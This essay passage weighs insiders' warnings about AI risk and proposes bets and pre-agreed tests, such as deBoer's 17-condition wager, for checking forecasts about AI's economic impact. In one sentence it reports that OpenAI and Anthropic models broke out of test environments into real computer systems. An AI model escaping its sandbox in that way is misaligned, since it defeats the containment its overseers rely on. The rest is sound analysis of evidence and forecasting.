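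More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

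The marketing explanation is hard to apply to Coxon. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. He therefore left with none, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could still gain if people came to see AI as more powerful. But he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be bad for those shares.

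Such warnings can also hurt the companies. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. OpenAI also shelved a model and Anthropic delayed one, which are bigger sacrifices than issuing a press release. Some executives may have calculated, as a cynic would argue, that a pause was unlikely to become law and that a company about to sell shares benefits from seeming both powerful and responsible. But that doesn't explain well why Hubinger, an employee, publicly said that his company has no plan for controlling its future products.

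### From sincerity to truth

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill people, because sincere people can be mistaken, as METR's programmers were.

Suppose a listener is certain that a researcher is sincerely afraid. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 60% of researchers in that position would be afraid if AI were likely to cause a catastrophe, and 40% would be afraid even if it weren't, because they have read the same books and work among people who worry. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a listener who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 14%.

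Other insiders agreed with Coxon, but Hubinger and Amodei were his colleagues at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. The public also hears most about whichever of a large company's many employees resigns most dramatically.

It helps to separate what these people observed from what they inferred. Coxon worked among researchers at both companies, so he is a good witness to what they say in private. Hubinger leads alignment research, so he is an excellent witness to whether Anthropic has a plan to align superintelligence. He said the company did not "yet have a plan" and was not clearly on track to have one. Neither man can draw on comparable experience when estimating the risk of human extinction, and Jones is right that Coxon's posts gave little detail about how it would happen. A reader could reasonably accept everything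 the two said about their workplaces and still doubt the 10% estimate.

Ball's criticism applies mostly to the 10% figure. Journalists should have asked where that figure came from. But they would also have been wrong to ignore what Hubinger said about his own department because they found his views on extinction far-fetched.

### When testimony deserves more weight

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that could seriously harm the person who made them. The reasoning is that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that his worry was about the future. His statement is easier to believe because it weakened his own case.

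What counts as speaking against one's interest is less clear when the speaker is already rich. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, warned repeatedly that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. A fall in the share price would have cost him a great deal of money but probably not changed how he lives. He had also worried about AI for years before the sale, which shows that he didn't invent the worry to promote the shares, but also means that his November warning was not a sign of new evidence.

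Testimony is also worth more when it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Coxon predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and transform any field overnight. He gave no date, so in two years his supporters and critics could both claim to be right. The claim that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030 is even harder to disprove, because it could still be true if nobody died. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The announcements were embarrassing for both companies, and they described particular events that the owners of those systems could confirm or deny.

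The most valuable support comes from people who repeat the measurement without relying on the advocate. Anthropic's staff, for example, estimated that the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain what the estimate meant and suggested that a third party survey the employees instead. METR (2026) had concluded in a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey that the answers provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

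Researchers can also design experiments that don't depend on what people believe about their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't keep the tasks that suited AI best out of the study. But the pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

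METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

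This estimate doesn't contradict the employees' claim of a fourfold gain, since people can work much faster and still have to wait for computers to train a model. But it is better evidence of a real effect, because it doesn't rest on the employees' impressions alone. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't fully check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's word.

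## Bets and tests agreed in advance

In 1998 a distinguished geneticist told Fredrik deBoer's high-school class that the Human Genome Project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years, deBoer recalled in an interview summarised in TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The prediction had a deadline and could easily have been checked in 2008, but the geneticist lost nothing by being wrong.

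A bet adds a price for being wrong. It also makes both sides agree on a date and a measurement before they know the result. The stakes say something about how likely each side thinks the event is:

break-even probability = amount risked / (amount risked + amount to be won)

Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even if their chance of winning is 25%, so they should accept the bet only if they think their chance is higher.

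### deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" within three years, as quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. In a passage that Kling quotes, deBoer said he chose economic indicators because they are more or less objective, while people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

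DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions were true on February 14, 2029. The right-hand column shows how likely traders thought each condition was, according to *Will the US economy still be "normal"* on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

| Condition | Traders' estimate |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
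| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its starting level | 87% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
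| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Real median pay in computer and mathematical jobs has fallen by no more than 60% | 92% |
| College graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school diploma | 87% |
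| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

According to TBPN, which gives only deBoer's side, Alexander wanted a ten-year bet instead. They had not agreed on terms by February 18, and no agreement seems to have followed. DeBoer took this as typical of people who make an extravagant claim and then retreat to a safer one when asked to commit to it.

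That may be fair to people who predict mass unemployment within two or three years, but it doesn't fit Alexander's published views. On his June 2026 figures, there is about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then spreads within three years (25% of 25%, if the two are independent), and even then the change might not come until 2030. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and GDP rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Someone who believes this should expect a fairly normal economy in February 2029. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but he says he gave events only about a 20% chance of moving that fast.

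DeBoer's complaint was mainly about Dario Amodei's predictions of huge job losses, so Amodei would have been a better person to challenge.

### Seventeen ways to lose

DeBoer has to be right about all 17 conditions, while Alexander needs only one of them to fail. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60

This is close to Kling's estimate of 60% and to the 61% that traders gave in a separate Manifold market on the whole offer, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* But multiplying the traders' estimates in the table gives only 8%, so they did not treat the conditions as 17 independent risks of 3% each.

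The price for the whole offer, 61%, is much higher than 8% because the conditions tend to fail together. A depression that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also cause output and share prices to collapse. The highest price consistent with the table is 71%, the figure for its least likely condition. Since 61% is much closer to 71% than to 8%, the traders apparently expected either a normal economy on almost every measure or an upheaval that would violate many conditions at once.

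These prices are only a rough guide. A trader who pays 92 for a claim that will be worth 100 in three years earns less than 3% a year, so traders have little incentive to correct a price that is slightly too low. One trader thought each condition had at most a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupational categories.

The job-category condition matters more than all the others. The traders gave deBoer a 39% chance of losing and that condition a 29% chance of failing, which leaves a 10% chance that he would lose only for other reasons. He also didn't say how broad a category had to be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into fewer than 25 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each detailed occupation has a one-in-2,000 chance of halving within three years for ordinary reasons. The chance that at least one of 800 does so is 33%, compared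 with about 1% for 22 major groups with the same individual odds.

Kling warned that deBoer could lose his bet because some tiny category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A trader gave the example of interpreters and translators, whose jobs AI could easily cut by half. That loss would matter a great deal to translators, but it would not show that AI had disrupted the whole economy.

### How much could change while deBoer wins

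The other conditions have the opposite problem of allowing too much change. DeBoer could win even if the economy grew by 10% a year, or if productivity grew by 6% a year, more than twice its 2025 rate. Professional and business services, which employ roughly 22 million Americans, could lose seven million jobs without breaking his conditions. Even if none of the workers who lost them found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about four percentage points.

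One Manifold trader objected that people would notice growth close to deBoer's limit, for instance because their neighbours were buying new cars. The offer is therefore harder on believers than the bystander standard, because deBoer could still collect his money even if an ordinary observer could see that AI had changed the country.

He explained the wide limits in a comment under Kling's post. Unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, and he found it hard to choose thresholds that another catastrophe wouldn't cross. Narrower limits would detect smaller effects of AI, but a pandemic or a banking crisis would also be more likely to decide the bet.

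The wording also leaves room for disputes. For example, deBoer doesn't say whether the Gini coefficient is for income or wealth, and the American figure for wealth is already well above 0.60.

### Three bets that people did agree

Other people have managed to agree on terms. Caplan and Karnofsky bet on the size of the world economy. The economist Benjamin Moll posted the terms of a bet on American growth, which he and four other people had agreed on X, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). On the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus bet on a crash in the AI market. (This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not the critic Gary Marcus.)

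| | Caplan and Karnofsky | Moll and others | Remmelt and Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it | American output per person rises 15% above its previous peak within a year | Revenue falls below a set level for at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
| Deadline | End of 2044 | End of 2033 | End of 2026 |
| Stakes of those who expect it | $1,000 to win $5,000 | $60,000 to win $240,000 | $5,000 to win $25,000 |
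| Break-even probability | 17% | 20% | 17% |

World output has to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. If growth stayed at 3% and then jumped to 30%, Karnofsky would win if the jump came at the start of 2041 but lose if it came a year later. The terms also count a halving of output as a win for him, because he thinks AI could be very good or very bad for the economy. But they don't require AI to be the cause, so he would also win if a nuclear war halved output.

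Caplan judges his own bet. He has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody has to pay, but backup judges will still name a winner.

Moll's bet leaves much less to judgement. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho bet against it. They named the government data series and decided how to handle revisions. They agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 101 within a year, it would have grown by 19% from the bottom but would be only 1% above its peak. They also agreed to count only humans if official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

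Remmelt and Marcus set their thresholds at $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic and $8.5 billion a quarter for Nvidia's data-centre business. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, while Marcus put it at about 4%. Each therefore expected to make money on average, $2,500 for Remmelt and $3,800 for Marcus.

With less than a month to go, Remmelt has almost certainly lost. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic several billion. By Todd's count, their combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about six times the threshold.

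This is good evidence against a collapse in demand for AI by 2026. But Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought the companies might keep most of their subscription revenue. The bet measured revenue and ended three years before his deadline, so his prediction could still come true.

### Why someone might turn down a bet

If the predicted transformation happens, money may be worth much less to the person who bet on it. Suppose Karnofsky thinks a dollar would be worth only half as much to him in a world with four times the output. His $5,000 winnings would then be worth $2,500 to him, and his break-even probability would rise from 17% to 29%. Someone who gave the event a 20% chance could reasonably refuse the bet. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because, if he wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, although by then the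 money might come too late to help.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. In 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 3%, he would do better to borrow from the bank, however likely he thinks extinction is. Caplan gets a better return than a safe bond would pay in every future where he is alive to spend it. The terms are therefore very weak evidence of what either man believes.

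Bettors who have to set money aside for years also lose the interest it could have earned. Moll and the others avoided that cost by relying on one another's honour, which works only between people who trust each other to pay.

Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into investments. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares. Like the enthusiasts, they expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is what matters most to an investor. Share prices can help settle whether AI is a bubble, but they can't easily distinguish people who fear powerful AI from people who welcome it.

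Bettors may also have motives that the odds don't show. Remmelt planned to spend his winnings on organising resistance to weakened AI companies. He regarded the bet as a hedge, so he might have accepted it even at poor odds. A reader of the post pointed out that the same $5,000 is a much greater sacrifice for a student than for a well-paid programmer. Someone who refuses a bet may be unable to afford the loss.

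Refusing every bet at any odds and over any period is more suspicious. Alexander, however, proposed a different deadline.

Even a clear result should often change opinions only a little. Replying on Econlib to Cowen's objections to betting, Caplan said that a lost bet is an "ironclad reason" to have less confidence in the loser's theory, though it doesn't prove the theory wrong. How much less depends on the odds. Suppose one forecaster gave Moll's growth surge a 20% chance and another gave it 5%. If the surge doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 95, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 54% to 46%. If it does happen, the ratio is 20 to 5, and the listener should favour the first by 80% to 20%.

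### What a fair test would need

A test can be more informative than deBoer's offer if the two sides score each question separately. Each side writes down a probability, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one side says 60% and the other says 20%, their penalties are 0.16 and 0.64 if the event happens, or 0.36 and 0.04 if it doesn't. With separate scoring, an unlucky year for translators would hurt deBoer's score on one question out of 17 instead of losing him the whole bet.

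The two sides should disagree about the answers to the questions chosen. The state of the economy in early 2029 is a poor choice for Narayanan and Kapoor and their *AI 2027* critics, since both camps expect it to look much as it does now. Neutral forecasts could also help remove questions whose answers are almost certain. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so AI forecasters could do this job more easily.

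To find out where a prediction went wrong, the test also needs measurements at several stages. These thresholds and dates are only examples:

| Stage | Deadline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | End of 2027 | AI satisfactorily completes 80% of week-long assignments that independent testers pick at random from ordinary office jobs |
| Diffusion | End of 2029 | Half of a random sample of large firms let AI do such work without a person checking every piece |
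| Effects on firms | End of 2031 | Firms that reorganised around AI produce 25% more per employee than similar firms that did not |
| Effects on the economy | End of 2035 | American output per hour is 15% above its earlier trend |

Picking the assignments at random stops advocates and sceptics from choosing jobs that favour their side. Comparing similar firms reduces the problem that made deBoer set such wide limits, because a recession would affect both groups. The testers would still have to check that the reorganised firms weren't already growing faster.

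Each of the four views should face a result that would embarrass it:

| View | Embarrassing result |
|---|---|
| Wait until an ordinary observer can see the change | AI passes the first three stages on time and the economy then surges, so people who waited lost years of preparation |
| Judge by capability | AI passes the first stage, but neither firms nor the economy have gained much by 2035 |
| Large effects come slowly | The economy passes the last threshold by 2029, or AI passes the first stage and even the most thoroughly reorganised firms have gained nothing by 2035 |
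| Claims of inevitability distort decisions | Officials who hear that AI is inevitable make the same choices as officials who don't |

The slow view needs two such results because it would count against the view if a surge came within three years, or if one never came.

The fourth view needs a separate experiment because it concerns how claims affect people, which the economic measurements would not test. Researchers could give 200 city councils the same facts about an AI system and tell half of them, chosen at random, that every city will soon have one. They could record how many councils in each group asked about alternatives or how to end the contract. If the two groups behaved alike, critics of inevitability claims would have to explain how such claims cause harm.

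Both sides should also choose a neutral arbiter before the test begins. Moll and the others left that choice until a dispute arises, but by then each side will know what ruling it needs and may prefer an arbiter who seems likely to give it.
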